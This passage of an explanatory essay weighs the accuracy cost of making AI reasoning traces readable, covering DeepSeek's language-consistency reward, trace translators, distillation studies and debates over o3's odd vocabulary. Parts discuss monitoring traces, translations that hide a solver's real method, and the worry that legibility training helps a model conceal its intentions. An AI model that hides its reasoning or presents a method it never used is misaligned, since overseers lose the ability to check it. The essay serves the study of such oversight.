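Suppose a solver writes "3 × 12 = 38, 38 − 6 = 30", and a translator turns this into "3 boxes of 12 pens make 36 pens. Giving away 6 leaves 30." The translation is sound and readable, so it is more useful than the original to a shopkeeper who wants to check the 30. But it hides the solver's false arithmetic, so a developer looking for errors in the solver's reasoning would not find them there.

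Kim and Lee call their translator "faithful", meaning only that its answer matches the solver's. The reward does not require it to keep the solver's method. If the solver copied 30 from the margin of the question, the translator could present a calculation that the solver never did. The translator might keep the method in most cases, but their experiment did not test this.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish the text a model writes before its answer from an explanation it writes afterwards. They argue that people who explain themselves after the fact aim to teach or convince, and that their explanations may reveal little about how they reached the conclusion. The paper accepts such explanations as useful, but objects to treating either kind of text as showing what happens inside the model.

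So a reader who wants to check an answer can use a translation instead of the original trace, but one who wants to monitor the model needs the original as well. Kirchner and colleagues suggested a translator as future work partly because training the original trace to be legible might make it easier for a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI has warned more generally that rewarding how a trace looks can improve its appearance without changing what the model does.

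### Keeping a trace in one language

DeepSeek rewarded a simpler kind of readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained almost entirely on right answers, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

*R* = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

If the target language is English, a 200-word trace with 20 words in Chinese gets a language reward of 0.9. DeepSeek added this directly to the rest of the reward. If a right answer is worth 1, a right answer with this trace gets 1.9, and a wrong answer with a trace entirely in English gets 1. A right answer always gets at least 1, so the language reward can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

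The language reward can still have a strong effect, because GRPO compares replies within a group. Suppose all eight replies to a question are right, four entirely in English and four with 90% of their words in English. With the outcome reward alone, every advantage would be zero. With the language reward added, the scores are 2.0 and 1.9, the mean is 1.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The all-English replies get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the outcome reward alone had marked four replies right and four wrong.

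DeepSeek measured the effect on accuracy by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language-consistency reward. The reward kept the traces consistent, whereas they increasingly mixed languages without it. Mathematics scores were comparable, but coding scores were lower with the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* plots these results and calls the loss slight, but gives no figure for it. The company accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces.

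The scores of the full-sized model at different stages suggest a larger cost, but they are harder to interpret:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 50.0% |
| After training on readable example traces | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
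| Finished DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

Mathematics scores fell sharply after training on the readable examples, which DeepSeek attributed to the small number of examples. The finished model recovered on the AIME, but not on the Chinese olympiad or the science questions. We cannot attribute these losses to readability, because the training data, the balance of tasks and other things also changed between stages. The experiment with the smaller model is better evidence because it changed only the reward.

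Making traces readable may reduce accuracy more in languages that a model knows less well. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model may reason in English when a question is in neither English nor Chinese. *Think Natively* (2025) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained to reason in the language of the question. Without its language-consistency reward, the model was more accurate but answered every question in English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved its results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and questions whether developers should remove mixing at all. A reader who knows only Arabic would need a translation to follow the more accurate trace.

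### Clear traces as training material

Developers also train small models on traces written by larger ones, and the traces that people find clearest may not be the best for training. Bhambri and colleagues found that raw DeepSeek-R1 traces were harder to understand than summaries but usually better for training. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on 3,798 questions about which events in a passage happened at the same time, using one of several kinds of trace. All but Qwen3-8B did best with raw traces.

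A program produced one kind of trace by picking out the relevant facts from the passage. These traces were correct by construction, and people found them the clearest. Raters gave them 4.84 out of 5 for being easy to follow, compared with 3.46 for raw traces, and rated the mental effort of reading them at 2.31, compared with 4.65. But models trained on these traces were among the least accurate.

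The four kinds of trace differed in length and content as well as clarity. The summaries had to be under 100 words, and the program's traces contained little beyond the relevant facts, while raw traces often ran long and included false starts and checks. The small models may have benefited from the extra working in the raw traces rather than from the confusing presentation. To separate these effects, researchers would have to rewrite the raw traces clearly while keeping all of their content.

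Each rater saw only five examples and did not look for errors, so the scores measure how clear the traces seemed. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) appears to describe the same study, with the same groups of 25 raters, so it does not add independent evidence. The results also cover only one narrow task. In the maze experiments by Valmeekam and colleagues, Qwen3-8B did best after training on correct traces in plain English, so a trace can be both clear and useful for training.

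Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose traces for accuracy and produce separate explanations for users. Kambhampati and colleagues, an overlapping group, go further and criticise the effort to make traces readable at all, using DeepSeek-R1 as an example. In their view, a trace that reads like human thought gives users false confidence. They also criticise DeepSeek's celebration of an "aha moment", when a trace seemed to show a sudden insight. A person might say "aha" because something has changed in their mind, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state and that the word only becomes part of the text the model continues from.

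This is a good reason not to treat readability as a sign of sound reasoning, but a weaker reason to stop caring about readability, because people cannot find errors or harmful plans in a trace they cannot read.

### Do traces drift away from readable language?

The legibility tax could grow if models tend to move away from ordinary language as they improve. Some researchers expect this shift because outcome rewards don't depend on whether traces are readable, and length penalties encourage abbreviation. Others think strange traces result from particular training choices that developers can change.

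The LessWrong essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, by 1a3orn, takes the second view, based mainly on traces from DeepSeek-V3.2. As the model worked through puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it began to drop verbs and spaces, shorten "Dog" to "Dg" and occasionally insert Chinese. DeepSeek had penalised long traces in training, so these changes look like the beginning of a compressed private language.

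But the abbreviations did not save tokens. "Dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. A model under pressure to invent an efficient code should do better than that, so 1a3orn concludes that the model was imitating the hasty notes of people in its training data. Some of the Chinese supports this. In one trace, the phrase for "also don't know" contained a wrong character with the same pronunciation as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese phonetically.

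This is good evidence about the origin of this shorthand, though the token counts come from a few short examples. It is less reassuring about readability because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, a person's private notes can be in English and still mean nothing to anyone else.

The strongest evidence for drift comes from OpenAI's o3, whose traces include phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the comments on the essay, a researcher who had worked on a study of these traces argued that the problem went beyond a few odd samples. The word "overshadow", for example, appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The researcher said that the repetition came mostly from later safety training, but that words had already shifted in meaning while o3 was being trained to solve problems.

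Those who blame training choices reply that o3 is unusual. Another commenter had read traces from many other developers' models, including some more capable than o3, and found all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI's next models learned from o3's traces. If so, their odd vocabulary is not separate evidence of a general tendency.

Their opponents answer that other developers may have trained their models' traces to be readable. DeepSeek did so openly, and Anthropic did so by accident when it let graders see some traces. But if readable traces are attributed to undisclosed training and unreadable ones to natural drift, no observation of a finished model could count against the theory. Developers rarely disclose enough about their training to settle the question.

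Controlled experiments are more informative. In both OpenAI's word-problem experiment and DeepSeek's test with the 7-billion-parameter model, the model had first learned from readable text, but its traces still became less readable when the reward ignored readability. Neither experiment shows that this drift is inevitable, or that it would continue until the traces became a new language.

The effect of correcting drift depends on whether the strange words are useful. If they do something that ordinary words could not do as briefly, removing them will reduce accuracy or require more computation. If they are only habits that training failed to remove, a developer can filter them out with little effect on either. The token counts for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the small loss from the language reward both point towards habits. For o3, the two sides agree that the repetition probably did nothing useful,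 but disagree about the rest of its unusual vocabulary.

### When the cost is real, avoidable or unmeasured

Accuracy drops most clearly when a model has to solve a problem and convince a weaker reader in the same text. The two experiments on joint training both found a large drop, but they used easy problems and older models, and their methods may have inflated the result. Requiring a small model to reason in a language it knows less well also lowers its accuracy, though a better training set in that language might reduce the loss.

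For readers who only want to check an answer, much of the loss in accuracy looks avoidable. A developer can leave the solver's trace unconstrained and have a translator write a second text for readers, which takes more computation but loses almost no accuracy. Some rewards for better traces, such as the one for checkable claims in chess, also preserved accuracy without a translator, but the studies did not test whether people found those traces easier to follow.

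No one has measured the accuracy cost of readable traces for the people to whom it may matter most, those who need to know how a current model reached its answer. A translation cannot serve them unless someone shows that it preserves the original reasoning. To measure the cost, researchers would have to train two copies of a strong reasoning model, one with a reward for readable traces and one without, and compare their accuracy. They would also have to test whether people find more errors in the readable traces and check that the answers still depend on what those traces say.
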